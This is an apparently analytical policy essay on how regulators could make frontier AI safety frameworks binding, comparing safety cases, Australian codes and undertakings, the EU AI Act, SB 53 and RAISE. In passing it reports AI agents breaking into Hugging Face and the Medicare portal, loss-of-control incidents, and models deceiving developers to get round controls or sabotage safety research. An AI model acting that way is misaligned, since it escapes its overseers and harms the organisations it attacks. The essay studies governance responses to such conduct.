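Stelling and colleagues list the kinds of argument that developers usually make: that a model is incapable of causing the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. In the invented example, the company would struggle to argue that the model is incapable, because it has already crossed the cyber threshold. The danger also comes from criminals, so an argument about what the model is likely to attempt would be only part of the answer. The company would have to rely mainly on the argument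 about safeguards.

The regulator would probably decide against release for now, because two competent evaluators disagree by a factor of 100 and the company hasn't explained why the higher estimate is wrong. But the disagreement is about customer checks, and the company can test those by hiring people to apply for 200 accounts with false papers. If two of them got through, the evaluator with the higher estimate would have good reason to lower it, and if 80 did, the other evaluator would need to justify the lower one. The safety case gives the company a practical way to change the decision, which a refusal based only on a numerical limit would not.

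However, the definition also contains the word "acceptable", which made the clause vague. A safety case is a way of presenting proof, so the regulator must still choose what the company has to prove. It could require proof that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, that no reasonable safeguard is missing, or both.

A company could write a safety case in 2026, but the regulator would have trouble finding independent people to check it. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testers were paid by the developers they tested, and OpenAI indicated that external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely. Khan argues that the United States does not yet have agreed evaluation methods or certified assessors, and that developing them will take years. Settling definitions can also take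 years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

Even a well-funded safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. AI developers could likewise assume that a model is safe because it has passed every test so far. Pistillo proposes tying safety cases to frameworks so that a weak case leads to stronger safeguards and the company updates the framework with what it learns, but this would help only if somebody were willing to call a case weak.

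### Rewriting the clause

A regulator could combine these tests. It could require a safety case, set a numerical limit that the case must meet, and require every reasonable safeguard even when the risk is already below that limit. Best current practice would be the minimum. The invented clause might then read: "We will not release a model that completes the regulator's test attack until the regulator has accepted a safety case. The case must show a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 on the higher of two independent estimates, with no reasonably practicable safeguard left out."

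The test attack would need precise rules. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the first trigger for stronger safeguards should be any reliable sign that a model can complete the full attack on a cyber range. Evaluators would fix the number of trials and the amount of computing power in advance, because a model that fails with little computing power may succeed with more. They would not need to estimate the damage in dollars. Models have improved quickly since the spring, so a regulator adopting this trigger now should expect most new frontier models to meet it and should focus on the safeguards.

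The regulator could also reduce the gap between the estimates before it rules on them. Ayobami points to American bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a recession. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve supplies common scenarios, although banks can still use their own models to work out the effects. An AI regulator could give both evaluators the same assumptions about how many criminals will try to misuse a model and how skilled they are. The evaluators might then share a mistaken assumption, but the regulator could correct it in one place.

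None of this settles how to rank safety against benefit. Testing in a cyber range can't provide the answer, and an unelected regulator is badly placed to choose one. Parliament made that choice for family courts when it made the child's interests paramount. It could make a narrower choice here by putting the prevention of mass deaths and similar disasters ahead of commercial benefit and leaving smaller harms to ordinary balancing. The hospital would still be a hard case, because its patients could die in an attack that the model made possible or in one that the hospital would have prevented with earlier access to the model.

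## Regulators that already make private commitments binding

Some regulators already give legal force to terms written by companies or their trade associations. Australia does this in online safety and competition law, and the European Union can now do it for AI models. These regulators' tests are no more precise than the ones compared above, so their experience is a fair guide to what a frontier AI regulator would face.

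### Braithwaite's plan for enforced self-regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that governments could never afford enough inspectors to control corporate crime, and that companies often had better inspectors of their own. At an Australian drug factory he visited, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But companies that regulated themselves voluntarily tended to ignore their inspectors when the advice was expensive to follow.

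Braithwaite wanted to give those private inspectors legal backing. The government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would invite citizens' groups to comment, then approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. The company would also set up a compliance group, independent of the managers it inspected. Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that this group was tough enough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime.

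Karen and John can choose whether to apply for consent orders, but a company under Braithwaite's scheme would have to write rules. Placing the same requirement on developers would avoid the need to give them a reason to apply. The legislature would still set minimum standards. For example, it could tell a mining agency to reject the industry's current state of the art as a safety standard, or to approve only rules that would halve deaths by a certain year.

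Of the eleven advantages Braithwaite claimed, precision is probably the most useful for AI. Many countries require companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, and a company in trouble can usually find an eminent accountant to defend whatever it did. If the company had written its own detailed accounting rules, which an agency then approved, a prosecutor would only have to show that it broke them. The same would be true of an AI developer that replaced "meaningful uplift" with a named test and a pass mark.

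He also expected rules to change faster. When researchers discovered a new danger, the agency could tell every company to write stricter rules immediately. Willing companies would start following their new rules while the agency was still arguing with the rest. Under ordinary regulation, every company would wait for the final text.

American regulators had already tried parts of the scheme. Coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. In another case, Chrysler built cars that departed from the specifications in its approved application. It argued that their emissions were still within federal limits, but an appeal court upheld the penalties. On that reasoning,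 a regulator could penalise a developer for skipping a promised test even if the model turned out to be safe.

### What approval would cost and how companies might cheat

Braithwaite conceded that an agency might spend more on scrutinising thousands of private rulebooks than it saved from simpler rules. Mine safety officials told him they could approve most plans in a couple of person-days, but an innovative plan could take up to 30.

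Every frontier safety framework would be an innovative plan, but there would be few of them. If twelve developers each submitted four versions a year, and each version took 30 person-days to review, the regulator would need six or seven full-time reviewers. Checking a safety case would take much longer, but even if it took ten times as long, the regulator would need only about 65 reviewers. It might be harder to find that many people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer.

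Braithwaite had a weaker reply to the objection that companies would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would go over the wording more carefully than any official, and some harmful clauses would get through. He admitted there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies also find loopholes in laws they didn't write. He suspected that short, specific rules would give them fewer loopholes, but thought only evidence could settle the question.

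Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most that managers who couldn't openly overrule the compliance group might still cut its travel budget or give it the worst offices. His main protection for the group was the criminal penalty for a director who failed to report, along with a direct line to the chief executive or a committee of the board. He had seen compliance staff at drug companies win arguments against managers who wanted to put profit first, so he thought the arrangement could work, though not perfectly.

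Braithwaite's rules on secrecy would need changing for AI. The American drug regulator had agreed not to ask routinely for the findings of companies' internal quality units, because staff might be less frank if they knew officials would read their reports. Braithwaite likewise let a company keep its compliance reports private as long as managers acted on them. Under this rule, OpenAI could have kept its loss-of-control incidents private as long as its managers had dealt with each one promptly. Such secrecy may be tolerable for a weak batch of tablets, but an AI regulator needs to know about near misses because other developers could make the same mistake with a more capable model.

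### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribes, because officials who depend on a company for information and meet its staff every week may start to see problems as the company does.

Negotiating with one company at a time could make this worse. Braithwaite pointed out that environmental groups would fight a weak national pollution standard but might never notice a weak permit for one factory. People who fished nearby, though, might object to the permit and ignore the national debate. In the mines, local protests had sometimes forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a roof plan. He would still have kept some limits non-negotiable, such as the maximum amount of coal dust in the air.

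Ten years later, in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), he and the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed a larger role for public interest groups. The groups would comment on each company's draft rules and, where feasible, have a seat on its inspection team, as a union might for workplace safety. Ayres and Braithwaite called this three-way arrangement tripartism. In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, Braithwaite still warns that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

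*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a review of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence, and questions whether their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare. A public interest group has its own donors and ambitions, and a company can befriend it as easily as it can befriend an official. Ayres and Braithwaite's case for tripartism rested largely on game theory, so it doesn't show how such groups behave in practice.

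The conditions for regulatory capture are all present in frontier AI. There are few developers, they hold most of the information, and an official who understands their models could probably earn far more by working for one of them. The government may also want something from developers, as Australia did when it sought investment from Anthropic. An outside group would help only if it could see unredacted test results, and developers could reasonably object to sharing some of those on security grounds. A regulator could address this by vetting a few outside reviewers and letting them publish their conclusions without the dangerous details.

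Ayres and Braithwaite suggested default rules as an alternative to making every company write rules. These would resemble the penalty default discussed earlier, but give the public a larger role. The agency and a public interest group could negotiate the defaults before any company applied to replace them. The defaults could favour the group with the least power, so that the stronger party had to justify any change.

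### How Australia registers online safety codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations write codes for whole sections of the internet industry. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, must first ask them to draft a code, according to eSafety, and she can register it only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code is enforceable against every company in that section, including those that had no part in writing it.

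In April 2022 the eSafety Commissioner asked industry associations for codes covering eight sections of the industry, from social media to internet providers and equipment makers. The dates are in eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. These first codes dealt with the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. The associations had until September, and then until November, to submit drafts. The Commissioner later gave them until 31 March 2023 to revise and resubmit all eight.

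She registered five codes. She refused the code for messaging, dating and online games, and the code for apps, websites and file storage such as Apple's iCloud, because neither contained appropriate community safeguards, according to the press release on Medianet (2023). One of her main concerns was that the drafts did too little to make services detect known images of child abuse.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner delayed her decision on the search engine code because the draft didn't cover material that a search engine might generate itself. After industry associations had written the draft, Microsoft and Google announced that they were building generative AI into their search engines. The associations rewrote the code, and she registered it in September 2023. A family court registrar who emails parents for an amended timetable before making consent orders does much the same.

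The Commissioner wrote binding industry standards to replace the two codes she had refused. They took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusals and a year after the first five codes. The refusals eventually led to stronger rules, but until then messaging and file storage services had no binding rules of this kind.

The second round, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, began in July 2024. In April 2025 the Commissioner told the associations that none of their drafts was good enough and gave them until 20 May to submit better ones, according to eSafety. Everingham reported in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that the Commissioner then accepted three codes but asked for further commitments in the others, which covered social media, app stores and AI systems, among other things. The last six codes took effect on 9 March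 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

This time she didn't have to replace any of them. The associations may have conceded because they had seen her write her own standards in 2024 and expected her to do it again. That would fit Mnookin and Kornhauser's account of bargaining in the shadow of the law, but two rounds are too few to be sure. Public pressure to protect children online had also grown, and Parliament had just set a minimum age for social media.

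In both rounds, it took about 20 months from the Commissioner's first request until registered codes covered most of the industry. The search engine code took three months longer in the first round. A frontier developer can release several models in that time.

### What the codes do about AI

The search engine code requires companies to stop their AI features from producing child abuse material. The Commissioner's standard for apps and websites also covers generative AI services with a high risk of producing such material and platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face. The newer codes cover simulated pornography, including deepfakes, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). They also restrict sexual conversations between children and AI companion chatbots.

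These rules cover what an AI system shows people. They contain no capability thresholds and would do little about a model that can break into a hospital's network. Still, the Commissioner has shown that a regulator can bind AI companies to terms the industry drafted, and can send those terms back when the technology changes.

Under the government's draft digital duty of care bill, a code could explain how to meet a duty that applies even without a code. The government said in November 2024 that the policy would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A company whose code the Commissioner refused would still owe that duty while she wrote a replacement, which would largely close the 19-month gap.

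It might also end industry's role in drafting the codes. Delia Rickard, who led an independent review of the Online Safety Act, recommended that the regulator write them itself. A duty designed for online platforms also might not cover a developer testing an unreleased model, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such a test.

### Undertakings to the competition regulator

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can make one company's promises binding without waiting for the rest of its industry. Under section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, a company can offer the ACCC a written undertaking about matters covered by most of the ACCC's powers. The ACCC can accept or refuse an undertaking but can't impose one, although in practice its staff tell the company what they would accept. It keeps a public register of the undertakings it accepts.

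In August 2025 Google offered an undertaking to remove terms from its contracts that had led phone makers and telecoms companies to install its search engine as the default. Google said that it didn't agree with all of the ACCC's concerns. It could make the promise without admitting every allegation, and the ACCC got the change it wanted without having to prove each one at trial. (The ACCC still took Google to court over past agreements with Telstra and Optus, and Google agreed to ask the court for a penalty of $55 million.)

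If a company breaks its undertaking, the ACCC has to go to the Federal Court. The court can order the company to comply, hand over any financial benefit it gained from the breach, and compensate people who lost money, and can make any other order it considers appropriate. The company's promise doesn't become a court order until then, so it has a little less force than Karen and John's consent orders, which bind them from the start.

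Evidence on whether undertakings work is limited. In *Restorative Justice in Business Regulation?* (2004), Christine Parker thought the ACCC's undertakings could repair harm and improve a company's conduct, but worried about the power a regulator has when it negotiates in private and no judge tests its case. Many undertakings require a compliance programme. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses and found that most had only partly set up such systems, although those that had faced ACCC enforcement had done more. The companies described their own systems, so the survey can't show that undertakings reduced law-breaking.

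The form of an undertaking would suit a safety framework well, since one company writes the undertaking and one regulator accepts it. But a developer that has broken no law has little to gain from making its promises enforceable, whereas Google offered its undertaking when it faced a possible court case.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes the legal duty that an Australian developer lacks. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and respect copyright, among other things, and it adds safety duties for the most capable models, which it classes as posing a "systemic risk". *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how to meet these duties.

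Independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, so it is less of a private document than a safety framework or a parenting plan. But its safety chapter requires each signatory to write its own framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can object to the framework but does not approve it, so the company's own thresholds don't become law.

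The European Commission and a board of national representatives found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. This kind of assessment establishes whether following a code is enough to comply with the law, as the Commission explains for a later code on labelling AI-generated content. A company that signs can then use the Code to show that it is meeting its duties. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this in some other way.

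The first list of signatories, published that August, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Until July 2026, the Commission could have gone further by approving a code under Article 56 of the original Act and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. This would have strengthened the Code's legal standing beyond the companies that signed it, although the Act didn't spell out exactly what a company like Meta would then have had to do. The Commission does not appear to have used the power. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, replaced the relevant paragraph with one that mentions only assessment and monitoring (Council of the European Union, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

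EU lawmakers kept the fallback in paragraph 9 of *Article 56*, which lets the Commission write common rules if no code was finished by August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither has happened. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments made a similar change for the labelling code, allowing common rules only if the code falls short. The EU has given up the power to endorse a code, as the Australian Parliament did with registered parenting plans, but it can still replace a code with common rules.

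### Commitments that the European Commission can make binding

The AI Act's closest counterpart to consent orders is Article 93. If the Commission is worried about a model, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. Before it does, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

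The company in the invented example has a model that is good at cyberattacks and customer checks that may not keep criminals out. The AI Office tests the checks and finds that people can pass them with false identity documents. The company offers to verify every customer's identity within 30 days and to let an outside firm test the new system twice a year. If the Commission accepts, those promises become legally binding on that company alone. The company then avoids an order to withdraw its model, and the Commission doesn't have to argue at length about whether the risk justified that order.

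*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission reopen proceedings it had closed if the company doesn't keep its commitments, if it gave misleading information, or if the risks change significantly. A registrar who makes consent orders has no such power. In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

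The penalty for breaking a binding commitment is less clear. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, include failing to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, but don't specifically include breaking a commitment that the company offered. The Commission could argue that the breach infringes the Act more generally, though the company's lawyers would contest this. It could also reopen the case and fine the company for the original problem.

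Commitments can also reduce a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take into account any commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice when it sets the amount. This is close to the discount suggested earlier as a way of attracting developers, although the Act doesn't specify how large it should be.

The Commission does not appear to have made any commitments binding under Article 93 by December 2026. It could only do so from 2 August, when that part of the Act began to apply, so four months without a decision is weak evidence that it won't use the power.

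### Who can refuse, rewrite or replace the terms

| Endorser | Who drafts the terms | What it can do with a weak draft | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family court | The parents | Ask for changes or dismiss the application | A judge decides, but only if someone brings a contested case |
| eSafety Commissioner | Trade associations | Ask for changes or refuse to register it | Her own binding standard |
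| ACCC | The company | Negotiate or refuse | A court case, if it can show a breach of the law |
| European Commission, Article 93 | The company | Negotiate or refuse | A request to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model |
| European Commission, Article 56 | Independent experts, with industry comments | Find the code inadequate | Common rules for all providers |

None of these procedures allows the endorser to rewrite a weak draft and treat the company as having agreed to the new version. This limit is less serious when the endorser has a good fallback, because it can tell the company what to change, and the company will usually prefer its own wording to the regulator's.

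The fallbacks vary a good deal in strength. A weak one is enough for the family court because Karen and John both want the orders. The ACCC's fallback is only as strong as its case, so a country that copied undertakings for frontier AI would also need to put a safety duty on developers. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is the strongest, at least on paper.

But the Article 93 process starts only when a regulator has a concern, whereas Karen and John can get consent orders without a dispute. A developer in good standing that wanted the EU to endorse its whole framework would have nowhere to apply. General validity was only for a shared code of practice, so it would not have covered one company's thresholds.

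The eSafety Commissioner's procedure is the easiest to adapt, provided that a regulator lets each developer submit its own framework and writes default rules first. The Commissioner began writing her standards only after she had refused the two codes. If a frontier AI regulator published default rules before inviting drafts, a developer whose framework it refused would have to follow those rules from the day of the refusal.

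## Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks without approval

A regulator that refuses weak frameworks needs staff who can recognise them, and default rules take time to write. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) avoids both problems by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it, without anyone approving it first. This is like making Karen and John's parenting plan enforceable on the day they signed it, whatever its terms.

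### How SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second. Only "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a safety framework. Other developers covered by the Act must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

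A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
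- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- running the company so that staff carry out all of this
- managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

The company only has to describe its approach. For instance, it must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside assessment. It also sets no capability threshold or limit on risk.

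Once the framework exists, the company must comply with it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It has a defence if a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a test has still failed to comply.

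The company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Read literally, this would let a company drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The state could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but the Act isn't explicit about this.

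Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, so neither a hospital that suffered an attack nor a rival developer could sue under the Act. The penalty depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. Employees whose job is to manage these risks have a separate right to sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high" under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had used since 2023. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

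OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had shown no sign that it could. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its own wording "ambiguous". The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on approximations. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought the wording was clear.

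If the attorney general sued, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguity against whoever wrote it. When a state seeks a penalty, courts tend to interpret it in the defendant's favor, so a developer would benefit from drafting badly. A legislature that copied SB 53 could fix this by applying the contract rule to frameworks. Ambiguities in consent orders seldom reach a judge, because a registrar who can't tell what a clause means can ask the parents to rewrite it.

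Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Parents can also split their promises between consent orders and a parenting plan, but a registrar reads the orders before they become binding. SB 53 did not assign any official to compare OpenAI's two documents.

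Much of the binding document is vague or optional. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". It describes three tiers of ability in cyberattacks but attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. It promises not to release a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but gives no figure for what is acceptable. The document covers models OpenAI has released, but covers models used internally only "in some cases".

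In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company had not published a risk tier in any category for its major releases since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

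The missing tiers may not be a breach, because OpenAI never clearly promised to publish a tier for every model, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives it wide discretion. The missing loss-of-control assessment looks harder to defend. OpenAI states in the binding document that it currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. If it made that estimate for Astra, the Act required it to publish a summary. If it made no estimate, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI might answer that its other tests assessed the same risk under a different name.

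No court has ruled on any of these allegations. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the lack of a public case doesn't mean the office has decided against bringing one.

When California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, it relied on older laws. SB 53 would have been hard to apply. Most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The state could have tried to use OpenAI's framework instead, in which the company writes that it runs its models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted "by default". OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed to the words "by default" and to the framework's limited coverage of unreleased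 models.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The tougher version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law even while fully following its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, and they dropped the prohibition.

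As amended, the Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

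New York also has a new office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the Act. Large developers must register themselves with this office but not their frameworks, so the process differs from registering a parenting plan or an online safety code. On 17 November, the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will therefore have specialist staff but, like California, no procedure for approving a framework.

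A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would bring New York closer to having an endorser. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models. The auditors would resemble the licensed certifiers in Ball's scheme, but developers would have to use them.

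Congress could override both states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

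In a June 2026 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan warned that Congress might override state laws before anyone had agreed on the tests a federal law would need. Developers could be under no working state or federal law in the meantime.

### Australia's six planned duties

On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced that his government would legislate safety and security standards for frontier developers and set up a regulator to enforce them. The government had commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported that its agent had got into the Medicare portal. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Some commit it to very little. For example, it agreed to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches but did not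 promise to introduce them.

The plan would give developers six duties, including allowing independent evaluation of their models, maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notifying the government of incidents. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing a safety and security framework.

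Some of this goes further than California's law. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare access, because nobody died and the agent caused no catastrophe. A duty to notify the government of incidents would cover it if Parliament defined "incident" more broadly than California did and specified how many hours or days "rapidly" means. Controls at every stage would also apply while a company was training and testing a model, a period that OpenAI's binding framework in California only partly covers.

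The government has not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects it in early 2027, but the government's statement doesn't give that date. The government has defined frontier companies only as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Parliament will need a definition closer to California's numerical thresholds, or a company just behind the leaders won't know whether it has to comply.

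The announcement leaves open whether the regulator would approve frameworks or only require them. A duty to disclose a framework suggests that it would only require them. The government has said that the regulator could impose significant penalties, but it has not announced any power to reject a weak framework. Independent evaluation could only partly make up for this. Suppose an evaluator found that a company's framework would let it release a model that could hack into hospitals. If the regulator could only enforce the framework as written, it would learn of the danger but could not act until the company broke one of its other duties.

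### A family agreement that no court checks

Australian family law also lets couples make private terms binding without outside approval. Since December 2000, they have been able to make a binding financial agreement, which settles how they will divide their property, and whether one will support the other, if they separate. They can sign one before, during or after a marriage. If the agreement meets the statutory requirements, a court generally can't divide the property it covers in any other way.

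Independent legal advice replaces the court's check. Before signing, each person must get advice from their own lawyer about how the agreement affects their rights and about its advantages and disadvantages. The lawyer then signs a statement that they gave this advice. The lawyer doesn't have to think the agreement is fair, and the client can still sign after being told it is terrible.

That happened in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017). Ms Thorne (both names are pseudonyms) was 36 and living overseas, with no substantial assets, when she met Mr Kennedy online. He was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. She moved to Australia to marry him. About ten days before the wedding, he took her to see a lawyer about an agreement and told her the wedding would not go ahead unless she signed. Under the agreement, she would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000,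 adjusted for inflation, if they separated later without having children.

Her lawyer told her not to sign the agreement. By then her parents and sister had come to Australia for the wedding, and she signed it four days before the ceremony. That November she signed a second, similar agreement, again against her lawyer's advice. The couple separated in 2011.

The High Court set both agreements aside. Most of the judges found that Mr Kennedy had exercised undue influence over Ms Thorne, and all of them found that he had acted unconscionably by taking advantage of her weak position. She had understood the terms, but the trial judge had found that she was powerless to refuse them, and legal advice could not change that.

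The public is in a similar position to Ms Thorne, whose lawyer explained the faults in her agreement but could not give her the power to refuse it. OpenAI publishes its safety framework, and experts have explained its faults in detail, but publication doesn't allow anyone outside the company to refuse it.

She at least had a remedy, because under the Family Law Act a court can set aside a financial agreement for reasons including unconscionable conduct and fraud, which covers hiding an important fact. SB 53 has no similar remedy. The attorney general can sue a company for omitting one of the ten subjects from its framework, but not for covering them badly. A legislature could let courts set aside a framework if the company concealed something important when writing it, such as that it had lost control of its agents many times.

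Couples who skip court approval face more uncertainty later. After the Family Court required strict compliance with the formalities in *Black v Black* (2008), many people could not be sure that their agreements were binding, and Parliament had to relax the rules. Couples who seek consent orders pay a fee and wait a few weeks, but a court has at least looked at the terms before either of them relies on them.

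Karen and John also cannot use a financial agreement to settle where the children live. Parliament let adults bind themselves without a court when mainly their own money was at stake. Money for a child is a partial exception, because parents can make binding child support agreements in much the same way. But they need court orders to make arrangements for the child's care binding. By that logic, a safety framework should be treated like those care arrangements, because the public, like a child, doesn't sign it.

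### What California gained and gave up

SB 53 bound the largest AI companies in California three months after the governor signed it, while each round of the Australian eSafety Commissioner's online safety codes took about 20 months. Enforcing SB 53 takes lawyers who can compare a company's promises with its conduct, so California didn't have to recruit people who could judge a capability threshold. Outsiders can also do some of that work. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, built its allegations largely from documents that OpenAI had published.

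Because California doesn't approve frameworks, a company there also can't tell a court after a disaster that a regulator's experts had read its framework and found it adequate, and it has no approving official to befriend or mislead.

But the Act, like deception law, gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promises an outside test of every model risks a penalty if it misses one, while a rival that says only that it "may" seek outside tests risks nothing under that clause, even if it never does. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 required little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and not breaking it.

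The first year offers some support for this worry. OpenAI now has a binding document full of qualifications and a voluntary one that it says goes further. But the binding document also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, partly because the EU's Code of Practice applies to it too. Legal force seems to have made OpenAI's promises both broader and looser. This is only one company in one year, and comparing several developers' frameworks from before and after January 2026 would provide much better evidence.

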